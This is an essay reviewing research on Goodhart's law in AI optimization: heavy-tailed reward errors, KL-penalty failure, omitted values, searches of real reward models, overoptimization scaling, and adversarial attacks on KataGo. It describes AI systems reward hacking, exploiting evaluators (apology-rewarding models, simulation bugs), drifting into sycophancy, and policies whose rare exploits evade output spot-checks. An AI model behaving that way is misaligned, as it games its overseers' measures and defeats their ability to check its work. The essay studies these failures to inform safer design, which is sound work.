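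In a search of a million options, the winner would be worth about 0.5, compared with about 2.2 if the model made equally large errors on every option. Making the model perfect on exceptional options lowers the winner's value because those options no longer benefit from overestimates, while ordinary ones still do.

Dependence between the error and V can also make the outcome far worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, but very large errors are more common for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average V of the selected options falls without limit. This can happen even when the variance of the errors is arbitrarily small, so the correlation between U and V can be arbitrarily close to 1. The average can fall this far only because V has no lower limit. If V ran from 0 to 100, the damage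 would be bounded, but the worst outcome could still be a disaster.

### Training with a penalty for departing from a reference policy

Kwa and colleagues also studied the usual way of training chatbots, which uses a KL penalty to discourage divergence from a reference policy. They proved that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any average score and any limit on divergence above zero, some policy reaches the score while staying within the limit.

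Such a policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous score. Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above x is (0.1/x)³, like the errors in the table. A new policy could score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, which would raise its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.22. Or it could score above a million one time in 100,000, which would raise the average by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0004. If scores followed a standard bell curve, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

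If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have nearly the same average V, so it earns a huge score while doing almost no extra good. This result doesn't require V and the error to be independent. If V is heavy-tailed, a small divergence guarantees nothing about V. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, another account of the result, notes that V could even go to minus infinity. The policy would also be hard to detect, since someone checking its outputs might have to read 100,000 of them to find a strange one.

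A matching positive result does need independence. If V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's V rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

The negative result shows only that such policies exist. Training might never find one, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. Developers could also avoid the problem by limiting how much more likely the new policy can make any action, or by capping the scores. A model that scores plans from 0 to 100 already has such a cap, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But a cap can distort a goal that has extreme values. Capped rewards would give a stock-trading AI the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one. And in the earlier example, model A picked a disaster even though its scores were capped at 100.

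Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for high-scoring text. The best result scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02, which is too small a gain to justify the divergence.

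This is decent evidence that that model's scores are light-tailed, but weaker evidence about its errors. The same sampling test would probably not detect the heavy-tailed errors in the table, because the largest of them among 16,000 options would be around 3, and ordinary variation in V would hide it. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also warns that heavy tails are more likely when rewards depend on open-ended real-world results. For example, wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed, and AIs trained in physics simulations have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times greater than normal.

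### Whether real errors behave like added noise

Some alignment researchers object to treating U as V plus an error. Any U can be written this way, because the error is defined as U minus V. The strong assumption is that the error is independent of V, which implies that whenever V is one point higher, U is also one point higher on average, even among the strangest options a search can reach.

It is hard to believe that the error is independent of V when the model learned from ordinary cases. Suppose a value model has learned that residents' approval is a sign of a good city plan, as it usually is among ordinary plans. A search might find a plan that includes a campaign so manipulative that residents would approve of anything. Among plans like that, U may be unrelated to V. If so, and if both follow standard bell curves, the error U − V has a correlation of −.71 with V. Selecting for high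 U then doesn't raise V on average, even though all the distributions have light tails.

Defenders of the approach answer that errors often are added terms. A value model might leave out something people care about, or give credit for something they don't, such as deceiving the people who rate the plans. That justifies writing U as a sum, but it doesn't justify assuming the terms are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge "seems to be violated in practice". The objection therefore weakens the optimistic theorems more than the pessimistic ones, because light tails guarantee a good outcome only with independence, while the result about the KL penalty holds without it.

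Kwa and colleagues also see signs in experiments that a reward model's error depends on V. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowered true reward, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the best explanation, and that it may arise because the features that produce large overestimates are themselves undesirable. They allow that the errors may instead have been heavy-tailed.

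A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a systematic rather than random error can do great damage. An algorithm recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm accurately reflects the user's original tastes but underestimates this drift. Across a wide range of algorithms, the measure had a correlation of .8 with the user's real satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then drew 100,000 algorithms and picked the one with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099. The user's real satisfaction with it was 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm in the sample. They caution that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

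Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which Goodhart's Curse applies. He noted that it does little harm in the bell-curve case, where picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. He also pointed out that the best state by V can score fairly well on U even when the best state by U is worthless. In a well-known thought experiment about an AI that maximizes smiles, making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering the world in microscopic smiley faces would produce no happiness.

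Later work has answered much of the question for independent errors, where the outcome depends on whether the error or V has the heavier tail. For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi have also covered errors that depend on V. For other kinds of dependence, researchers mostly have examples of what can happen, and no general rule for telling which example a given value model resembles. Such a rule would have to predict the average V of options with a given score. A harder search keeps helping as long as that average keeps rising with the score.

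The effect of choosing the highest score depends on how common the overrated outputs are, as well as on the size of the largest error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed value models on the same small set of outputs and calculates the exact effect of best-of-n selection with up to 4,096 candidates. Each model overrates its most overrated output by 0.9, and the average true reward without selection is 0.31. The first model overrates bad outputs that are rare before selection, so as candidates are added, true reward rises to 0.68 before falling toward 0.10. The second model's largest overestimate is for a bad output that is common before selection, and true reward falls as soon as candidates are added.

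The paper also tested optimization that could change the outputs only within a fixed budget. With the first model, it stopped at a true reward of 0.60 and avoided the collapse, but with the second, true reward fell to 0.04 at a budget of two. Limiting the search helped only when the worst errors were far from ordinary behavior.

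## How much harm an omitted or misweighted value does

Random errors hurt a search because some happen to favor bad plans. A value model can also make the same mistake about every plan, by leaving out something people care about or giving it the wrong weight. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake would ruin the outcome or only make it somewhat worse.

### The dispute over whether value is fragile

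In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that an AI with all but one human value could create a future worth almost nothing. An AI without a sense of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. One that valued pleasant feelings, but not what the feelings are about, might produce the feeling of having helped a friend without any friend being helped. One that valued everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with real discoveries and nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible. He allowed that leaving out some values would do less damage.

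Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that these examples set a value to zero, while a model trained on plenty of data is more likely to get its values slightly wrong. Faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet AI image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, typical of a person writing down human values from memory. Grace also couldn't think of a value system close enough to ours for an AI to learn by mistake that would still lead to disaster.

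Later evidence supports the comparison with faces in one respect, since any current chatbot can explain what is wrong with Yudkowsky's three futures. But critics of the comparison pointed out that an image generator produces typical faces, while a search selects whatever scores highest. The comparison also assumes that being slightly wrong about values matters as little as drawing a nose slightly too long, but that depends on how values combine.

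### Goods that add and goods that multiply

Suppose a city splits 100 units of money between housing (a) and parks (b). The table shows the true value of the split a flawed model would choose, as a share of the best possible value.

| True value V | The model omits b | The model halves b's weight |
|---|---|---|
| √a + √b | 71% | 95% |
| √(a × b) | 0% | 94% |
| a + 1.9b | 53% | 53% |

In the first row, each good has diminishing returns, and the best split is 50 units each for housing and parks, which gives a V of 14.1. If the model omits parks, the optimizer spends all 100 units on housing, and V is 10. If the model halves the weight of parks, the optimizer spends 80 units on housing and 20 on parks, and V is 13.4.

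In the second row, no amount of one good can make up for a complete lack of the other, so omitting parks leaves no value. Halving the weight here means halving b's exponent. In the third row, a unit of parks is always worth 1.9 units of housing, so the best plan is all parks. Halving the weight makes parks look slightly worse than housing, so the city gets no parks.

Yudkowsky and Grace are each right about the kind of error they consider, which is omission for Yudkowsky and a small error in weight for Grace. In his examples, Yudkowsky assumes that values multiply, so a perfect experience with no novelty, or a discovery with nobody to enjoy it, counts for almost nothing however good it is otherwise. The small errors in Grace's reply do little damage under any of the three rules. If the model's weight for parks is 10 percent too low, the city loses about 0.1 percent of the best value in the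 first two rows and nothing in the third.

The number of values also matters. If 20 goods add up as in the first row, omitting one loses only 2.5 percent of the value, but if they multiply, omitting any one loses everything. The complexity of human values therefore makes a single omission less serious when goods add up, but creates more ways to lose everything when they multiply.

Wrong weights can do only limited damage if V is a sum of parts that are never negative. Suppose a model understates some of the weights, but none by more than half, and gets the rest right. Each plan's score is then at least half of its value and no more than its full value. The chosen plan has the highest score, so its score is at least half of the best plan's value. Its value is at least as high as its score, so the city gets at least half of the best possible value.

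This guarantee fails when V includes harms. A plan that brings 60 points of benefit and 100 points of harm is worth −40, but a model that halves the weight of harm would score it +10, higher than doing nothing. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* includes a more extreme case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups are alike in many ways, but strong optimization would lead the first to a universe full of bliss and the second to an empty one.

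That example also weakens another of Grace's arguments, that because people's values differ even after careful thought, an AI with values in the human range might produce a future no worse than one some other person would choose. If people with similar values can want such different extremes, being within the human range isn't very reassuring. Few people ever get to pursue their values as single-mindedly as a strong search would optimize for them.

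### What happens to the goods a model leaves out

If an AI's model of human values omits parks, the AI will take money from parks whenever it can use that money for something the model includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In the paper's setup, people want more of several attributes of the world, every attribute uses up limited resources, and an AI maximizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy covers, and get a higher score.

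The result depends on every attribute competing for resources. A park built for recreation also cools nearby streets, so optimizing a model that omits cooling may still provide some. Stronger optimization would remove that cooling once it found a cheaper playground that offered the same recreation but was much hotter.

An attribute's lowest possible value may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the outcome must be terrible. They assumed that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. They proved that V then eventually falls below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but tell it to pursue only two of these. Whichever two they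 pick, V eventually drops below its starting value.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this assumption is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an omitted attribute may be unable to fall very far. For example, in the second row of the table, a law reserving 10 units for parks would raise the outcome from zero to 60 percent of the best. The assumption is too strong because it excludes any V with a lower limit, such as the city's scale from 0 to 100, where optimizing a proxy can still do harm.

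Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It is met if some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition is met, an AI that fully optimizes the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. This result applies even if V has a lower limit, and it requires only that people can rank states as better or worse.

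The argument is sound, but it applies only where Actual Balance holds. This condition clearly holds for breathable air, since no amount of housing could make up for losing it, but not for the color of the bus shelters. Whether the argument applies to a learned value model therefore depends on whether the model omits anything essential.

The harm also depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and an AI pursues only happiness. If both start at 3, their total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because more resources were unused at the start. Both outcomes are well below the best possible total of about 6.6.

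Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in U is also a gain in V. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Under some further assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute and its importance, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A more realistic, weaker version would be for a city to make small changes and ask residents about each one. This would reveal some omissions early, but it wouldn't work for a plan that replaces the whole city at once.

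### Why almost any error can cost something

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when optimizing a proxy is guaranteed not to make things worse. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks a policy above one that is truly better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that also omits the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Wrong weights can have the same effect. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

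Unhackable proxies become almost impossible once policies can involve chance. Suppose three plans are worth 0, 50 and 100, and a value model scores them 0, 60 and 100, which ranks them correctly. A policy that picks the best plan 55 percent of the time and the worst plan otherwise is worth 55 on average, so it beats the middle plan. But the model scores this policy 55 and the middle plan 60. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy that isn't constant can be unhackable for a nontrivial V only if it ranks every policy exactly as V does. The same result holds when the set is restricted to policies that score nearly as high as possible.

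They conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The argument that they are hackable is convincing, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized. In the example with three plans, the wrong ranking could lose at most 5 points, and the policy the model ranks highest is still the best one. The earlier 2e limit on regret also holds for hackable models. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They also proved that for any finite list of policies that aren't all equivalent, some imperfect proxy is unhackable and nontrivial.

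Laidlaw and colleagues call the standard too restrictive. Under their looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also discusses, a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it is worse than a reference policy. This is closer to the everyday meaning of harm.

### Why V can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between a proxy and the true reward as an angle. It represents each reward function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every action in every situation, adjusted for what is possible in the environment. If the angle between two arrows is zero, their reward functions rank all policies the same way.

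Suppose that each unit of money is worth 1 in housing and 1.2 in parks, but the value model has the two weights reversed. The angle between U and V is then about 10 degrees. Starting with an empty site, the AI always makes whatever change raises its score fastest:

1. It adds both housing and parks, and V rises along with U.
2. The 100 units run out with about 55 in housing and 45 in parks. At this point U is 111 and V is 109.
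3. The AI can now raise its score only by moving money from parks to housing. It continues until there are no parks, which raises U to 120 and lowers V to 100.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in more complicated settings. If the AI starts away from any limit on what is possible and the angle is less than 90 degrees, V rises at first. Each time the AI reaches a limit, it has to change direction, and V may begin to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle is small and more likely as optimization continues.

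In experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of a proxy increased in 19.3 percent of 30,400 results. Small drops were much more common than large ones. The proxies were blends of the true reward and a random one, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often learned value models would fail. The results do show that wrong weights sometimes do harm under strong optimization but often don't.

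The researchers also found a rule for when to stop. If people know that the angle is at most θ, the AI should stop once its score rises at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate, measured per unit of change in its policy. In the city example, the threshold is 18 percent of the fastest rate. When the money runs out, the rate drops to 9 percent of the fastest, so the AI stops with V at 109.

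The rule prevented a fall in V in every experiment, but it often stops while V is still rising, because it has to protect against every true reward function within the angle. The average loss of true reward was between about 10 and 44 percent, depending on the type of world. People would also have to estimate θ, for instance by comparing the model's scores with expert judgments, and an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee. Neth considers a simpler rule of stopping when things start getting worse, but people would have to notice in time, and harm can be slow to appear or hard to trace to its cause.

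### Which errors a good value model could still have

Even a very good value model will have some wrong weights, if only because people disagree about what the right ones are. Such errors should usually do little damage, as long as goods have diminishing returns and the model doesn't badly underrate serious harms.

A good model is much less likely to omit a familiar value, because people write constantly about boredom, false happiness and loneliness. Grace's argument is strong on this point, and the mistakes in Yudkowsky's examples are no longer likely.

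Some omissions are harder to rule out because a model can't learn how much something matters from data in which it never varies. If every city in a set of plans has breathable air, comparing those plans won't teach a model to value it. Other text fills this gap, but only for things that people have thought to write about.

A model's scores can also omit a value when a plan's description doesn't show whether the plan respects that value. Suppose a model accurately represents people's desire to be friends with their neighbors, but the written city plans it scores don't show whether neighbors will ever meet. Its scores can't reflect those friendships, so a search for high-scoring plans will sacrifice them for anything that raises the score. Better predictions of life in the finished city would fix this, but better knowledge of human values wouldn't.

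A third possibility is that the model includes every value with nearly the right weights but combines them wrongly. Suppose V is √(a × b), as in the second row of the table, and the model has learned 0.51a + 0.49b. For any split between 40–60 and 60–40, the model's score is within about 1.2 points of V, which is at most 50. But the plan it scores highest, at 51, spends all 100 units on housing, and V for that plan is 0.

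This is a case Grace couldn't think of, a value system that is almost right about ordinary plans and disastrous when optimized. It is too crude to represent a language model realistically, since a model's judgments would reflect that people want both homes and parks. But the earlier finding that a simple sum explains most of how models judge pairs of moral acts suggests that a subtler version is possible.

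Developers could look for such errors by taking a sound plan, removing one essential good at a time, and checking that the plan's score falls sharply. This only tests goods they think to list. People sometimes notice a good only once it is disappearing, as happened with dark night skies after electric light spread. A search that removes many things at once could remove one of these goods before anyone has written about it. This is possible even if, as optimists can reasonably argue, anything missing from centuries of writing about human life is probably minor.

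## What learned reward models favor when they are searched or optimized

The city and its value models are imaginary, but researchers have searched real reward models for the answers they rate highest. The results are the most direct evidence on whether premise 3 is true, that is, whether a search for the highest score returns a case where the value model is accurate.

### Scoring every one-word answer

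In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens include words, parts of words, emoji and bits of code.

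Two of the reward models came from the same developer but gave quite different results:

| Reward model | Among the highest-scoring answers | Among the lowest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma, 2 billion parameters | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | "Hitler", "murderers", words for rape, racial slurs |
| Built on Llama, 3 billion parameters | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination | fragments of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

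("Sonder" is a recent coinage for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.)

The top answers support premise 3. Picking the best of 256,000 options amounts to 18 bits of optimization, and many people would endorse the answers it found.

The bottom of the list is more worrying. The Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, and the Llama-based model did the same with "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. A search for high scores would avoid answers containing these words, which can also do harm. For example, a value model that marked down any mention of a minority group might steer a city away from plans that serve that group.

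The models also distinguished more finely among good answers than among bad ones. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In eight, scores depended more on how positive a word was than on how negative it was. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words mattered more in five of the models. A few answers, such as "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, so the two weren't simple opposites. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, although being common doesn't make something great.

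### Comparing the models with people

Christian and colleagues then compared the models with visitors to a website that shows two items and asks which ranks higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 people, covering more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged .29 between a model and the public and .55 between two models. If ties are ignored, these averages mean that a model and the public order about 65 percent of pairs the same way, and two models about 78 percent.

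Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Others chose "Compassion" or "Imagination", but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. Probably few people would call a sports bra the greatest thing ever. This is a clear failure of premise 3, and it occurred in a search of only a few thousand options.

Most of the models shared some errors. The public ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Averaging the ten models' rankings would keep this error, though it would probably remove the sports bra.

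The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The website's visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words. Reward models are also trained mostly on full answers to ordinary requests, so a bare phrase is an unfamiliar input, though a strong search is likely to find unfamiliar inputs too.

### Searching for longer answers

There are about 10^54 possible ten-token answers, too many to score. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a string of text and keeps swapping tokens to raise the string's score from the small Gemma-based model.

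The highest-scoring result for "What is the best thing ever?" was "Ultimate answer & undervalued: authentic Love. Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" (formatting symbols removed), which scored 9.7. On the similar question about the greatest thing, the best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one search found a string that scored 7.5 and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

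The first string is garbled but still about love, so the search kept some connection to what people value. The second doesn't answer the question, and part of it is just self-praise. The highest-scoring results were sensible words when the search covered every single token, but strings no sensible person would write when it covered vastly more options. Critics of premise 3 would expect this pattern.

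However, the evidence comes from one small model, and a chatbot would almost never produce such strings by itself. A search limited to fluent writing would miss these errors, though it might find others.

### Where the models' preferences come from

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of test to ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" words, which concern individual goals, such as freedom and success, and "communion" words, which concern relationships, such as love and family. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the top ten answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words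 and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The difference was already present in the language models that developers had turned into reward models. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma language models of various sizes, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "Love".

They then trained their own reward models on identical human comparisons, starting from either Llama or Gemma. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, both still differed from reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method preserved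 more of the original language models.

Love and freedom are both good answers, so this bias may cause little regret. But if a city trained two value models on the same opinions from its residents, one could lead to a plan full of shared courtyards and the other to a plan full of private gardens, and the residents' opinions wouldn't explain the difference. More data would help, as optimists would expect, but people would need to know about the bias to judge whether they had enough.

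Human ratings can introduce errors of their own. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write grading guidelines that reproduce a reward model's choices (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). The guidelines for a reward model trained on ratings from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users put relevance and concrete results above accuracy. They also described a preference for a confident tone and for answers that accept the user's premise. The guidelines for a reward model trained on experts' ratings put more weight on accuracy and avoiding invented details. A third reward model, for web pages, chose a page with broken buttons because it had the better layout.

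These guidelines are only approximate, reproducing about 76 percent of the choices made by the ordinary users' reward model. Sodhi and colleagues expect optimization to exaggerate the biases but didn't test this. Some evidence suggests that it can. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites work by Shapira and colleagues, who derived a formula for how training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic. Best-of-n selection changed the models in the direction the formula predicted.

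### How true reward rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiments on optimizing against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward, V. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

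The small model's score kept rising, while true reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the results:

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and true reward is measured from the chatbot's starting level. The constant α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon errors make it fall. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. A similar formula, with β multiplied by log d instead of d, fitted the results for reinforcement learning.

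According to the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks when d is α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is twice that, at four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, the search would have to reach about 50 billion before the chosen answer was no better than an ordinary one. Searching past the peak therefore loses some of the gain long before the result is worse than with no search.

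Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward peaked higher and fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues think true reward fell mainly because optimization pushed the chatbot into cases unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true in its training data but false for extremely long answers.

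Using a stand-in for people limits what these experiments can establish. The stand-in came from the same family of language models as the small reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes, which the experiments would count as correct judgments. The experiments also leave out any difference between what the stand-in rated highly and what people wanted.

### Whether better reward models prevent the fall

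*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which helps explain why model size matters.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports experiments in which the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment, the score on a separate, harder set of questions peaked at 31 percent around training step 240, then fell to about 28 percent as the training score rose to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the score on separate questions fell 22 points from its peak. Using explicit criteria didn't prevent the decline in either experiment.

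But Khalaf and colleagues' theorem also allows true reward to rise throughout, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each smaller model to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward these choices could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

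In the simplest version of the formula, 500 times as much data raises the peak by only about 40 percent. The same pattern appeared for all three sizes of reward model and when the researchers added noise to the labels. A formula with log M fitted nearly as well as one with √(log M), so the exact shape is uncertain, but both imply that each further improvement needs many times more data.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the pattern mathematically. In their theory, the number of candidates worth searching grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. To benefit fully from searching ten times as many plans, a city would need about ten times as many comparisons from its residents.

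The theory assumes that the value of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Optimists can fairly object that a model that captured why people prefer some plans should generalize much further. But the real reward models could generalize, and their peaks still grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. We don't yet know whether much more capable reward models would break the pattern.

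Better reward models therefore seem to raise the peak and delay the fall, but the experiments haven't shown that any level of quality rules out a fall. Higher accuracy also doesn't always help, as Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment showed.

### When a superhuman evaluator loses to a search

A value model might judge ordinary cases better than any person and still fail when an optimizer searches for its errors. The clearest example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and plays far better than any human, but the trained programs won more than 97 percent of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

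Amateurs could beat these opponents, but the opponents beat KataGo by leading it into positions that it badly misjudged. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first was to add positions based on the attack to KataGo's training, which its developer had already tried. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an opponent to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat that opponent. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network.

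The first two defenses worked well against opponents the programs had already played. But the researchers trained new opponents that found new ways to win. With each program searching heavily before every move, the new opponents won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, 42 percent against the program from the nine rounds, and 78 percent against the program with the new network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original one. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs hadn't learned what the variations had in common.

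The defenses helped somewhat. A newly trained opponent beat the program from the nine rounds 81 percent of the time when the program searched moderately, but only 4 percent when it searched eight times as much. Programs newer than May 2024 may also be harder to beat.

The Go results show that an evaluator far above human level can still be unsafe to search against. They are weaker evidence about value models. Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this leaves gaps in what they learn. A language model learns from a huge range of human writing, so it may have fewer such gaps. But mistakes about values may go unnoticed, whereas an exploited mistake in Go shows up as a lost game.

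### Correcting errors as the search finds them

Optimists can reply to all these results that when a search finds a bad answer with a high score, people can label it as bad and train the value model on it. The search then helps by finding the errors that matter most. The theorems of Fluri and colleagues concern a reward model that learns once from a fixed set of data, so they don't rule out correcting the model this way.

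*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an error that people could easily correct. A reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the chatbot trained against it learned to exploit this. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts during training by using information from inside the chatbot's network. This information could help catch errors early, because the chatbot's internal activity looked different when it was exploiting the reward model.

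Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining could help. Suppose developers retrain the reward model at regular intervals, so that training has k rounds, and the chatbot moves a total distance d from its starting point. Then the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

true reward = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

For a fixed total distance, going from one round to ten adds as much true reward as going from ten to a hundred. But the formula also implies that if the chatbot moves in each round only as far as it could safely have moved in a single round, the total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

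This assumes that each new reward model judges the new chatbot as well as the first judged the original. That may be too optimistic, because the chatbot's answers move further from anything people are used to rating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an analysis in which repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed the decline, but the gains shrank with each round.

How much retraining achieves depends on how many errors each correction removes. Suppose a value model badly overrates 100 of a million city plans. If people correct ten of them in each round and retraining creates no new errors, they will finish in ten rounds. With a 360-digit number of possible plans, people could never correct the errors one at a time, so each correction would have to teach the model about a whole class of similar plans. The nine rounds of Go training are discouraging because the program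 learned to beat each opponent but not to defend against the general kind of attack they all used.

More encouragingly, finding attacks in those nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. If AI developers are optimizing against a value model anyway, they have already used the computing power needed to find its errors, and fixing each one may take little more. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but nobody knows how large that collection would have to be. After all nine rounds, an opponent that used less than 5 percent of the program's training computation still found a new attack.

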